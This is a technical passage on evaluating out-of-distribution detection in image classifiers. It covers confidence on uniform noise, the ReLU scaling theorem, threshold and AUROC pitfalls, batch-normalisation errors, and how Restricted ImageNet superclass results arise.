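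Huang and colleagues treat uniform noise as the most extreme OOD input and use its mean feature vector as the centre of the OOD region. They assume that an image is more likely to be ID the farther it lies from this centre. They tested this on a ResNet-34 trained on 50 ImageNet dog classes, with other ImageNet photographs as OOD inputs. Their score had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.885 for softmax confidence. The comparison favours their method because it combines distances from several layers, using weights fitted on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. The result suggests that photographs of other subjects lie closer to the noise centre than photographs of dogs do, but it does not measure how tightly the noise images cluster.

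### The theorem on unlimited scaling

Hein and colleagues proved a theorem about ReLU networks that seems to predict high confidence on noise. For almost any image $x$, the network's confidence on $\alpha x$ (the image with every value multiplied by $\alpha$) tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise affine. For any given image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as the same ReLUs output zero, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The boundaries where this set of ReLUs changes divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides.

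As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ travels along a straight line away from the origin, the all-zero image. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Because there are only finitely many, the line must eventually stay in a single region for good. From then on, each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$:

$$z_k(\alpha) = s_k\,\alpha + a_k$$

The logit of the class with the largest slope $s_k$ eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which rules out ties for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

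Suppose a classifier has two classes and the line has reached its last region by $\alpha = 1$. Let the logits in that region be $0.3\alpha + 2$ for dog and $0.1\alpha + 4$ for bird.

| $\alpha$ | Dog logit | Bird logit | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | Bird | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | Dog | 0.88 |
| 50 | 17 | 9 | Dog | 0.9997 |

The theorem guarantees the result at the end of this table but not the one in its first row. Confidence can fall before it rises, and the final predicted class can differ from the one predicted for the original image.

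The theorem covers convolutional layers, residual layers and the common forms of pooling. It also covers batch normalisation, which ResNets use, because after training this step only shifts and scales values by fixed amounts. The theorem does not cover standard vision transformers, which use a smooth function in place of ReLU. Their layer normalisation also rescales each vector to a standard size, so the logits can't grow without limit.

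### Why the theorem does not settle the case of noise

Uniform noise is the case $\alpha = 1$. Its values fill the range from 0 to 1, so doubling them would push half of them above the maximum. Hein and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the theorem does not directly apply to images.

A uniform noise image is only about 15% farther from the origin than a typical photograph, and it is much closer than a white image. Root-mean-square pixel value is proportional to this distance. It is 0.58 for uniform noise and 1 for a white image, and the usual ImageNet means and standard deviations imply about 0.50 for a typical photograph. The theorem is about distance, but noise is unusual in its direction.

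Hein and colleagues also multiplied each of 10,000 uniform noise images by increasing factors, starting from 1, until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled values to the range from 0 to 1 and counted the images that still had a confidence above 95%. SVHN, one of the training sets, consists of photographs of house numbers. The third column below is calculated from the median factor $\alpha$, since clipping sets every original value above $1/\alpha$ to 1.

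| Training set | Median factor | Values that clipping sets to 1 | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

All four medians are above 1, so at least half of the original noise images had a confidence below 99.9%. The clipped images are valid pictures but no longer uniform noise. For the colour datasets, most of their values are at the maximum, so they are mostly white with scattered specks. The experiment shows that ordinary networks can be extremely confident about some kinds of noise within the normal pixel range, but it does not measure their confidence on uniform noise.

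### Reversion to a constant prediction

By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often approach a fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which the paper calls the optimal constant solution. For an ordinary classifier, this solution is the share of each class in the training data, or $1/K$ for each of $K$ equally common classes.

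They tested this on eight datasets, measuring how easily a simple classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training data and how far the network's predictions were from the constant. The predictions were generally closer to the constant when the inputs were easier to distinguish from the training data.

To find the cause, the researchers took networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them while gradually rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs. The more they altered an image, the weaker its signal became in the later layers. A trained layer responds mainly to a limited set of directions in its input, and the features of altered images aligned less and less with those directions. With little signal left, the biases determined the output. When the researchers set the signal to zero in one of the last layers, the biases alone produced almost exactly the optimal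 constant solution. They observed the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

Other work also finds that unfamiliar inputs produce weak features. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two features and found that house numbers from SVHN clustered near zero on both. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives, under idealised assumptions, that very long training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks the features of classes outside the training data towards zero.

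One of the exceptions involves noise. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the faces, the features became weaker and the predictions moved towards the constant, as expected. Impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, made the features stronger and moved the predictions away from the constant. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An ImageNet network that has learned the texture of chain mail could respond to uniform noise in the same way.

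Altering MNIST digits to fool the classifier strengthened the network's features and moved its predictions away from the constant output that networks tend to revert to on unfamiliar inputs. Worst-case noise is found by a similar search for images that fool the classifier, so this reversion does not protect against it.

### Weighing the two results

The theorem and the experiments describe different inputs, so they do not contradict each other. The theorem is certain, but it concerns a limit far outside the range of pixel values. Reversion occurs within that range, but only as a tendency with known exceptions, and most of the evidence for it comes from altered photographs or drawings rather than pure noise. The only transformer that Kang and colleagues tested processes text.

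*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also concludes that both results are correct in their own settings, partly because normalisation layers limit the size of internal signals. This is true of layer normalisation but not of batch normalisation in a trained ResNet. The paper adds that reverting to a constant can be the more dangerous behaviour, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. This is a concern when classes are unequal. If 60% of the training images show dogs, a network that reverts completely will label every unfamiliar image "dog" with a confidence of 0.60.

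Confidence on noise is often far higher than complete reversion would produce. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a mean of 0.77 on Gaussian noise, while complete reversion would give 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. Inception-v4 came closer, but its average of 0.084 for "kite" is still 84 times the even share of 0.001.

Confidence on noise therefore depends on where one small cluster of feature vectors lies relative to the classes. In a nine-class network, if the leading logit there is 1 higher than each of the other eight, the confidence is 0.25, and a lead of 5 raises it to 0.95. Ordinary training includes no noise images, so it does not directly control this lead.

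The repeated "bird" result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the training data can determine the label even when the initial weights change. But the four ImageNet networks in the table above were trained on the same photographs and gave four different labels, so architecture and training details matter too. Confidence can also vary when the label stays the same.

An error in preparing the noise images shifts the whole cluster of responses. For example, halving the contrast lowers the simple neighbour filter's average response from 0.167 to about 0.08 in every image. Running more noise images will not average out the error, because it affects all of them in the same way.

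## Setting the threshold and measuring separation

A network gives similar scores to different noise images, so a detector usually accepts nearly all of them or nearly none. FPR95 can therefore be 0% or 100% even when the noise scores are only just below or just above the threshold. Testing more noise images won't show whether the result would hold for another network or another kind of noise.

### From scores to results

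The procedure has four steps:

1. Score ID photographs that the network did not train on, such as the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. For a superclass task, use only photographs from the trained classes.
2. Sort the scores and set the threshold so that 95% of the photographs reach it. With 50,000 photographs and no ties, this is the 2,501st lowest score.
3. Score the noise images with the same network, settings and numerical precision.
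4. Report FPR95, AUROC, the threshold, and a histogram of the scores for each group.

Using training photographs in step 1 would set the threshold too high, because networks tend to be more confident on images from their training set. The detector would then reject more noise, but also more than 5% of new photographs.

The tester shouldn't adjust the threshold to the noise either. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out that benchmarks often use a different threshold for each OOD dataset, but a system in use needs a single threshold. They recommend choosing it from ID images, or from OOD images not used in the final test. In their example, an ODIN detector for CIFAR-10 with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet)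 and 50.9% of the house numbers from SVHN.

### When all noise images get the same score

Suppose that every noise image receives exactly the same score $c$. The detector then treats them all alike:

$$\text{FPR95} = \begin{cases} 0\% & \text{if } c < \tau_{95} \\ 100\% & \text{if } c \ge \tau_{95} \end{cases}$$

AUROC becomes a statement about the photographs alone:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > c\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) = c\big)$$

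Few photographs normally score exactly $c$, so AUROC is the share of photographs that score above it. Since 95% of photographs reach the threshold, FPR95 is 0% when AUROC is above 0.95 and 100% when AUROC is below 0.95.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report a confidence threshold of 0.38 for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. To see how AUROC changes near this threshold, assume that each 0.01 interval of confidence around it contains 0.25% of the photographs.

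| Confidence on every noise image | FPR95 | AUROC | False positive rate if noise is the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0% | 0.9525 | 4.75% |
| 0.39 | 100% | 0.9475 | 5.25% |

A difference of 0.02 in confidence changes the result from a complete pass to a complete failure, but changes AUROC by only 0.005. In the last column, the threshold is set to reject 95% of the noise, and the rate is the share of photographs that the detector also rejects at that threshold. Some papers call this rate FPR95 too, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some do not state which convention they use. Readers who see "FPR95 = 5%" for noise therefore need to check the definition.

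Real noise scores vary a little. If they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.01, about 16% of them exceed 0.38. An intermediate FPR95 therefore suggests that the cluster of noise scores spans the threshold. Bitterwolf and colleagues give 24 rates for smoothed and Rademacher noise as illustrations, and 20 are within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

The threshold is also an estimate. With 1,000 photographs, the share of all ID photographs below the estimated threshold has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Under the assumption in the table, this corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03 in the threshold confidence, so noise at 0.37 could pass or fail depending on which photographs the tester used. With 50,000 photographs, the threshold's standard error is about 0.004. When the noise scores are constant, the precision of AUROC depends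 on the photographs in the same way, and extra noise images do not improve it.

### Why the histograms matter

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors in three groups. Within each group, the detectors had nearly identical AUROC but very different score distributions. A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the two kinds of images without error. In the group with perfect AUROC, one detector left a wide gap between the scores of the two kinds, while another left so little room that a slightly different threshold would cause many errors.

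They propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. With confidence as the score, it reduces to

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\text{mean confidence on photographs} - \text{mean confidence on noise})\big)$$

A lower AUTC is better. If the mean confidence on photographs is 0.80, noise at 0.37 gives an AUTC of 0.285 and noise at 0.39 gives 0.295, so AUTC does not jump at the threshold. However, rescaling the scores changes AUTC but not AUROC, so AUTC is a poor choice for comparing different kinds of score. For noise, a simpler supplement is the percentage of photographs that score below the median noise image. In the example, this is 4.75% for noise at 0.37 and 5.25% for noise at 0.39, which shows that both results are borderline.

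A histogram also shows whether scores have reached their maximum. In half precision, a number format that many networks use for speed, every confidence above about 0.9998 rounds to 1. Suppose that 40% of photographs and all noise images have a confidence of 1. The AUROC is then 0.20 if the software counts ties as half, 0 if it ignores them, and 0.40 if it counts them as correct. Computing softmax from the logits in double precision removes most of these ties if the logits still differ.

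### How much evidence 10,000 noise images provide

If a detector accepts none of 400 noise images, the 95% upper bound on its acceptance rate is the rate $p$ at which 400 rejections in a row would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.75\%$$

With 10,000 images, the bound falls to 0.03%. Both bounds apply to one network, one threshold and one noise generator. A network whose noise scores lie just below the threshold would have the same bounds, even if retraining it would push those scores above the threshold.

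Suppose that mean confidence on noise varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b = 0.10$, and that confidence varies between noise images within one network with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = 0.01$. For $m$ networks and $n$ images per network, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}}$$

Testing one network on 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.10. Testing five networks on 400 images each produces a fifth as many scores but lowers the standard error to 0.045. The effective sample size, which is the number of fully independent scores that would give the same precision, is about 1 for the single network and about 5 for the five networks.

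Even five networks are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If all five pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar training runs that would fail is 45%. Bringing that bound below 10% takes 29 passes with no failures.

### Which repetitions add information

| What the tester changes | What the new results can show |
|---|---|
| The noise images only | A more precise rate for the same network and generator |
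| The training seed | Whether the result holds for other runs of the same training method |
| The architecture | Whether it holds for other kinds of network |
| The noise type | Whether it depends on contrast, colour or smoothness |
| The image size | Whether it depends on the number of independent pixels |

For each new image size, the tester should draw new noise images instead of resizing the old ones, and set a new threshold using photographs of that size.

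In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a DenseNet121 on ImageNet five times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images. Accuracy stayed between 74.25% and 74.46%, but FPR95 for RankFeat, a score that removes the dominant pattern from the network's features, ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% on the same OOD photographs. FPR95 for softmax confidence varied less, by at most about 5 percentage points on any of the four OOD datasets. These datasets contain natural images, whose scores are spread out. When the scores of noise images are clustered, a similar shift between seeds could change FPR95 from 0% to 100%.

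The choice of classes can matter too. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) divided the MNIST digits into known and unknown classes in five ways and ran each division with 100 seeds. The AUROC of softmax confidence varied considerably within and between divisions. In a larger set of simulations, chance largely determined which of the leading methods scored best when a comparison used only five runs. A tester should probably try more than one grouping of classes before making claims about superclass tasks in general.

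*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) likewise criticizes most earlier work on text classifiers for drawing conclusions from a single model. It uses five checkpoints (saved stages of training) for each model and repeats the experiment with three random seeds.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) used a larger design in *A noisy elephant in the room* to study the effect of wrong training labels. They trained three architectures on 22 versions of their datasets with three seeds each and saved two checkpoints per run, which gave 396 classifiers. These came from 198 separate training runs, and the two checkpoints from each run share most of their training history. Few testers can train this many models, but three to five seeds on one architecture would be enough to reveal a large difference between runs.

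### Scores in the wrong order

Some scores, such as confidence, are high for in-distribution (ID) images, while others, such as the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class centre, are low. If a program requires high values for ID images, the tester has to negate the distance.

Giving the score the wrong sign changes AUROC from $A$ to $1 - A$. In the example with noise at 0.37, AUROC would fall from 0.9525 to 0.0475 and FPR95 would rise from 0% to 100%. The tester should choose the sign from the score's definition before looking at the noise result. Flipping it afterwards because AUROC is low would hide a real failure, since some networks are more confident on noise than on photographs.

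An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector's score carries some information but tends to rank ID and OOD images in the wrong order. In *DisCoPatch*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) report AUROCs of 0.384 and 0.345 for one of their networks and conclude that it cannot reliably distinguish ID from OOD images. But at 0.345, the OOD image has the higher score in about two thirds of pairs of one ID and one OOD image, compared with half if the detector were guessing.

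If every noise image gets the same score $c$, an AUROC of exactly 0.5 means that half of the photographs score above $c$ and half below. This is different from guessing, because a rule that rejected only scores in a narrow band around $c$ would catch all the noise and few photographs. However, that rule would be fitted to one noise set, so its success would be little evidence that it works on other inputs.

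### Different treatment of photographs and noise

An error in preparing the photographs can change the noise result even if the noise images are correct. If the program leaves on the random crops and colour changes often used in training, confidence on photographs will probably drop, which would lower the threshold. If the threshold fell from 0.38 to 0.34, noise images with a confidence of 0.36 would go from a complete pass to a complete failure.

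A useful first check is whether the network's accuracy on the photographs matches the published figure. A second check is to score one photograph twice, once as an ordinary file and once as an array passed to the code that handles noise. If both routes are meant to apply the same steps, the two scores should agree except for small rounding differences.

### Batch normalisation in training mode

Networks process images in groups called batches. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use in most layers, shifts and scales each internal value $x$:

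$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. In evaluation mode, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are fixed values stored during training. In training mode, they are computed from the current batch, so each image's score depends on the other images in the batch. A batch of pure noise is then normalised differently from a batch of photographs, which in effect gives the network information about which group each image belongs to.

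*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) measured this effect in networks that estimate how probable an image is. The results are in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less probable image. In evaluation mode, a network trained on CIFAR-10 rated unfamiliar images of house numbers as more probable (2.44) than CIFAR-10 images (3.48). Switching to training mode raised the value for house numbers to 11.10, but raised the value for CIFAR-10 images only to 3.51.

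Caetano and colleagues found an equally large effect on detection. Their network was trained to distinguish ImageNet photographs from artificial ones, and they tested it on near-OOD images, which closely resemble the trained classes. With stored statistics, AUROC was 0.384. With the same weights but statistics from batches of 256 images, either all ID or all OOD, AUROC was 1.000 and FPR95 was 0%. They built a detector on this effect by cutting each image into patches and using the patches as a batch, so no one has to know in advance which images belong together.

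Neither of these experiments used a classifier, but *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) uses Gaussian noise to test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It attributes abnormally high internal values on OOD images to a mismatch between those images and the stored statistics. As a thought experiment, it replaces the stored statistics with those from a batch of OOD images, but says that assuming access to such a batch is impractical. A tester who forgets to switch to evaluation mode makes the same replacement by accident. This error could raise or lower a classifier's confidence, so it can produce a false pass or a false failure.

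Training mode can also damage the network for later tests, because it updates the stored statistics with every batch. In the PyTorch software library, each update keeps 90% of the old value by default. Running 10,000 noise images in batches of 256 takes 40 updates, after which the original statistics have a weight of about 1.5%. Switching to evaluation mode afterwards does not restore the original statistics, so the tester has to reload the network.

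To detect the error, the tester can score the same noise image alone, in a batch of noise, and in a batch of photographs. In evaluation mode, the three scores should agree up to rounding.

### Pass or fail instead of an average

Many benchmarks average results over several OOD datasets. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), for example, also reports an overall score, the plain mean over datasets. The standard deviation given with that score combines only the variation between seeds within each dataset, so it would not show whether one dataset's result was very different from the rest.

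Including noise in such a mean can reverse a comparison. Suppose detector A has an FPR95 of 30% on each of four natural datasets and detector B has 40%. With noise as a fifth dataset, B rejects all of it and has a mean of 32%. A's mean is 24% if it rejects all the noise and 44% if it accepts all of it. A shift of 0.02 in A's confidence on noise could decide which detector ranks first, even if its results on photographs stayed the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took the median over seven natural and simple datasets in 2024. Using the median prevents this reversal but can hide the noise failure completely.

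Bitterwolf and colleagues argue for separate pass-or-fail results because some errors are less acceptable than others. An FPR95 of 20% may be very bad for images of a single colour, but it is easy to miss in a mean that includes difficult photographs. They suggest a limit of 10%, which tolerates a few accepted images, but users can choose another.

Pass/fail results leave out detail. Rates of 11% and 100% both count as failures, and a pass does not show whether the noise scored far below the threshold or just below it. The number of failed tests can also mislead, because tests on similar kinds of noise may fail for the same reason but be counted separately.

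Reporting only a pass or failure loses little detail for clustered noise, since FPR95 is usually close to 0% or 100%. The tester can recover most of that detail by listing the exact FPR95, the threshold and the median noise score beside each result.

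## Superclass classifiers: how their confidence arises and what noise tests find

Suppose a 1,000-class network gives every class the same probability on a noise image, which is the least confident output possible. A tester who needs only nine broad classes can convert this output into a 58% or an 11% probability of "dog", depending on how they combine the original classes. A network trained directly on the nine classes can also give "dog" 58% on noise, but for a different reason.

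### The make-up of Restricted ImageNet

ImageNet numbers its classes from 0 to 999, and each Restricted ImageNet class groups a consecutive range of them. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) list the ranges in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*.

| Superclass | ImageNet numbers | Fine classes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 | 58.1% |
| Bird | 80–100 | 21 | 10.3% |
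| Insect | 300–319 | 20 | 9.9% |
| Primate | 365–382 | 18 | 8.9% |
| Fish | 389–397 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Cat | 281–285 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 33–37 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Crab | 118–121 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Frog | 30–32 | 3 | 1.5% |

The nine groups contain 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 fine classes. Some groups don't include everything their names cover. ImageNet has 59 bird classes in three separate runs of consecutive classes, and only one run counts as "bird" here, so robins, owls, flamingos and penguins are excluded. Sharks and butterflies are also excluded.

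These gaps don't matter for uniform noise, but they do matter for photographs from the other 797 classes, which researchers use both as training outliers and as an OOD test set. At least 52 of those classes show birds, fish or insects, so their photographs are not OOD under the strict definition. A network that confidently labels a robin "bird" is right, but the evaluation counts its answer as an error.

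The imbalance also affects the detection threshold. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per fine class, so the nine groups have 10,150, of which 5,900 show dogs and 150 show frogs. A threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects about 507, so a detector could reject all 350 photographs of frogs and crabs and still meet the requirement. AUROC and FPR95 on this task therefore mainly measure how well a detector separates noise from dogs. Listing the share of photographs accepted in each superclass would show whether a detector with a good noise result rejects many more photographs from the smaller classes.

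### Combining the outputs of a 1,000-class network

One way to get nine outputs from a 1,000-class network is to add up the fine-class probabilities within each group. The nine sums usually total less than one, because the 797 other classes have probability too, so the program divides each sum by their total. If $R$ is the set of 203 classes, group $G$ receives

$$Q_G = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} p_k}{\sum_{k \in R} p_k}$$

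When all the fine classes have equal probability, "dog" receives 118/203, or 58%, simply because it has the most classes.

Another way is to average the logits within each group and apply softmax to the nine averages. If all the logits are equal, the averages are equal too, so each group receives a probability of 1/9, or about 11%.

The first method, adding up the probabilities of the classes in each group, favors large groups. If all $n$ classes in a group have the logit $c$, the group gets the same probability as a single class with the logit $c + \ln n$. The added term $\ln n$ is 4.77 for dogs and 1.10 for frogs. The logits of the dog breeds would have to be about 1.7 lower than those of the bird classes before "bird" became more probable than "dog".

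The next table applies both methods to three outputs.

| Output of the 1,000-class network | "Dog" with added probabilities | "Dog" with averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all classes | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| "Doormat" at 0.90, equal probability for the rest | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| One breed with logit 15, other breeds 1, all other classes 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The second row is a realistic noise result, since the most common noise labels in the ImageNet networks described earlier were all outside the nine groups. Dividing by the total for the 203 classes discards the 0.90 for "doormat" and inflates the probabilities of the nine groups. Without that division, "dog" would receive 0.012. A tester can avoid the problem by keeping the 0.98 that falls outside the 203 classes as a tenth output, "other".

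In the third row, the network gives high confidence to one breed, but the 117 other breeds lower the average, so "dog" gets only 0.28. The same pattern of logits in the three frog classes would give "frog" 0.97. Averaging therefore removes false confidence on noise but also lowers confidence on real dogs.

Averaging also has a bias, towards small groups. If the logits on a noise image vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.09 over 118 dog breeds and 0.58 over three frog classes. A small group is therefore more likely to have an unusually high average. Since noise images cluster, the same small group may have the highest average on nearly all of them.

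Adding probabilities is the better rule for photographs, because the probability that an image shows a dog is the total over all breeds. If a network gives two similar breeds 0.50 and 0.45, its confidence rises from 0.50 on the fine classes to at least 0.95 on the superclasses. Grouping therefore raises confidence on photographs as well as on noise. The threshold rises too, so the tester has to set it again instead of reusing the one from the 1,000-class task.

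### Class frequencies in a nine-way network

A network trained with nine outputs needs no grouping rule, but it learns from unbalanced data. ImageNet has roughly the same number of training photographs for most fine classes, so about 58% of the photographs in Restricted ImageNet show dogs. Kang and colleagues observed that networks' predictions tend to revert toward the class frequencies on unfamiliar inputs. A network that reverted completely would label every noise image "dog" with a confidence of about 0.58.

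The tester can check for this by printing all nine probabilities. If they are close to the shares in the first table, the network is probably returning the class frequencies. A confidence of 0.95 in "dog", or of 0.58 in "frog", needs another explanation, such as a texture that the network associates with that class.

Subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit can remove the effect of class frequencies from the output. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite step, adding these logarithms to adapt a classifier that assumes equally common classes to unequal ones. In a nine-way network, the subtraction would turn the 58% answer into 11% for every class. It would also change the scores of photographs, so the threshold would again need resetting.

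### Why nine-class and 1,000-class confidence are not comparable

The minimum confidence, $1/K$, is higher with nine classes than with 1,000, and a gap between the two tasks remains well above the minimum. If the top logit exceeds every other logit by a lead $\ell$, the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{\ell}}{e^{\ell} + K - 1}$$

| Lead of the top logit | Confidence with 9 classes | Confidence with 1,000 classes |
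|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

A confidence of 0.13 from a 1,000-class network and one of 0.95 from a nine-class network can therefore reflect the same lead.

Confidence on photographs also differs between the nine-class Restricted ImageNet task and full ImageNet. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet and rescaled its logits to match its confidence to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 96.6%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, so its mean confidence on photographs must have been about 0.97. On full ImageNet, a network's 95% threshold can be as low as 0.38. A confidence of 0.58 on noise would be well above that threshold, but on the nine-class task it might be lower than the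 confidence on nearly all photographs.

The fair comparison is therefore between noise and photographs within each task, using AUROC or FPR95.

### Ordinary networks separate uniform noise from photographs

Three studies from Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen tested Restricted ImageNet classifiers with uniform noise. They are the study by Augustin and colleagues, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), and *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022). All three used ResNet-50 networks with nine outputs and used confidence as the basic score. Their natural OOD images included photographs of flowers, aircraft and cars.

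The table gives the AUROC of networks with ordinary training.

| Study | Uniform noise | Flowers | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.939 |
| Meinke and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) | 0.993 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.925 |

Only the 2022 study gives FPR95 for uniform noise. Its network wrongly accepted 0% of the noise images, 60.1% of the flowers, 50.2% of the aircraft and 73.2% of the cars.

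Meinke and colleagues reported their uniform noise results in an appendix and used smooth noise, made with a filter only 1 to 2.5 pixels wide, in their main results. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.989 and an FPR95 of 0% on this noise. Their FPR95 results for Restricted ImageNet do not include uniform noise.

None of these figures shows that confidence on noise was low. If 1% of photographs had a confidence below 0.58 and the network labeled every noise image "dog" at exactly 0.58, its AUROC would be 0.99 and its FPR95 would be 0%. The published results are therefore compatible with the class-frequency answer, and only the confidence values on noise could rule it out.

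The 2022 study also shows how including noise can improve an average. Its headline FPR95 for the ordinary network is 36.7%, the mean over flowers, aircraft, cars, smooth noise and uniform noise. The FPR95 is 0% on both kinds of noise, and the mean over the three natural sets alone is 61.2%.

### Training with outlier images

Each of the three studies also trained networks with outlier exposure. This method adds images from outside the classes to the training data and trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all classes. The outliers were photographs from the other 797 ImageNet classes and did not include uniform noise.

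Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) derived the output that an ideal network would give after this training. Let $p(i \mid x)$ be the probability that image $x$ is ID, and let $p(y \mid x, i)$ be the probability of class $y$ if it is. The output for class $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, i) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i \mid x)\big)$$

If the image is certainly OOD, the first term is zero and all nine classes receive 0.11. If it has a 10% chance of being ID, and would certainly be a dog if so, "dog" receives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Outlier exposure therefore lowers the confidence on noise from 58% to 11%, if the network treats noise like the outliers in its training data.

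The AUROC on uniform noise was 0.996 in all three studies, only slightly higher than with ordinary training, which had left little room for improvement. The gain on photographs was far larger. In the 2022 study, the mean FPR95 over flowers, aircraft and cars fell from 61.2% to 7.1%. On smooth noise, AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.980.

The same study tried two alternatives. One network had a tenth output for the outliers, much like the "other" output suggested above for grouped probabilities. Another had an extra output that estimated whether an image was ID and shared all earlier layers with the classifier. Every version had an FPR95 of 0% on uniform noise, so they did not differ at the usual threshold. AUROC was 0.988 to 0.989 for the tenth output and 0.978 to 0.987 for the scores from the shared network, all below the ordinary network's 0.993. On photographs, however, most of the scores did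 much better than the ordinary network's.

Smooth noise did change the ranking. In the shared network, the ID estimate alone accepted 3.3% of the smooth noise, while a score that multiplied it by the classifier's confidence accepted none. The combined score has the lowest mean acceptance rate in the study, 2.55% compared with 2.73% for the ID estimate. On the three natural sets alone, the order reverses, with means of 3.5% for the ID estimate and 4.3% for the combined score.

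### Adversarial training makes separation worse

Augustin and colleagues found that networks trained to resist deliberately altered photographs were the worst at separating uniform noise from ordinary photographs. They trained two such networks on equal numbers of ordinary and altered photographs, and these had AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.874 on uniform noise. An existing network trained only on altered photographs scored 0.959, and a network with ordinary training scored 0.987.

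The first two networks probably fail at the usual threshold, because their AUROC is below 0.95 and noise scores tend to cluster. The study does not report FPR95, so this cannot be checked, and the result would be less extreme if the noise scores were more spread out.

Adversarial training also lowered AUROC on photographs, to between 0.798 and 0.863 for the network trained with larger alterations. The paper describes such networks as highly overconfident on OOD images that show no features of any trained class.

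The remedy in the same paper, RATIO, combines adversarial training with a stricter form of outlier exposure. During training, a search alters each outlier to raise the network's confidence, and the network learns to give all classes equal probability on the altered version. Both RATIO networks reached an AUROC of 1.000 on uniform noise, as did ACET, which alters the outliers but not the photographs. The weak results therefore come from adversarial training on photographs alone, and training on altered outliers can prevent them.

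### Worst-case noise on Restricted ImageNet

Two of the studies altered the noise to maximise confidence, but they set different limits. Augustin and colleagues limited the distance between the original and altered images to 7. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each value changes by 0.018, or about five steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Meinke and colleagues allowed each value to change by at most 0.01, which limits the total distance to 3.9, so every alteration they allowed would also have been within the limit of 7.

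The table shows AUROC before and after the search. The last column gives the range over the natural image sets: four in the 2020 study, and flowers, aircraft and cars in the 2021 study.

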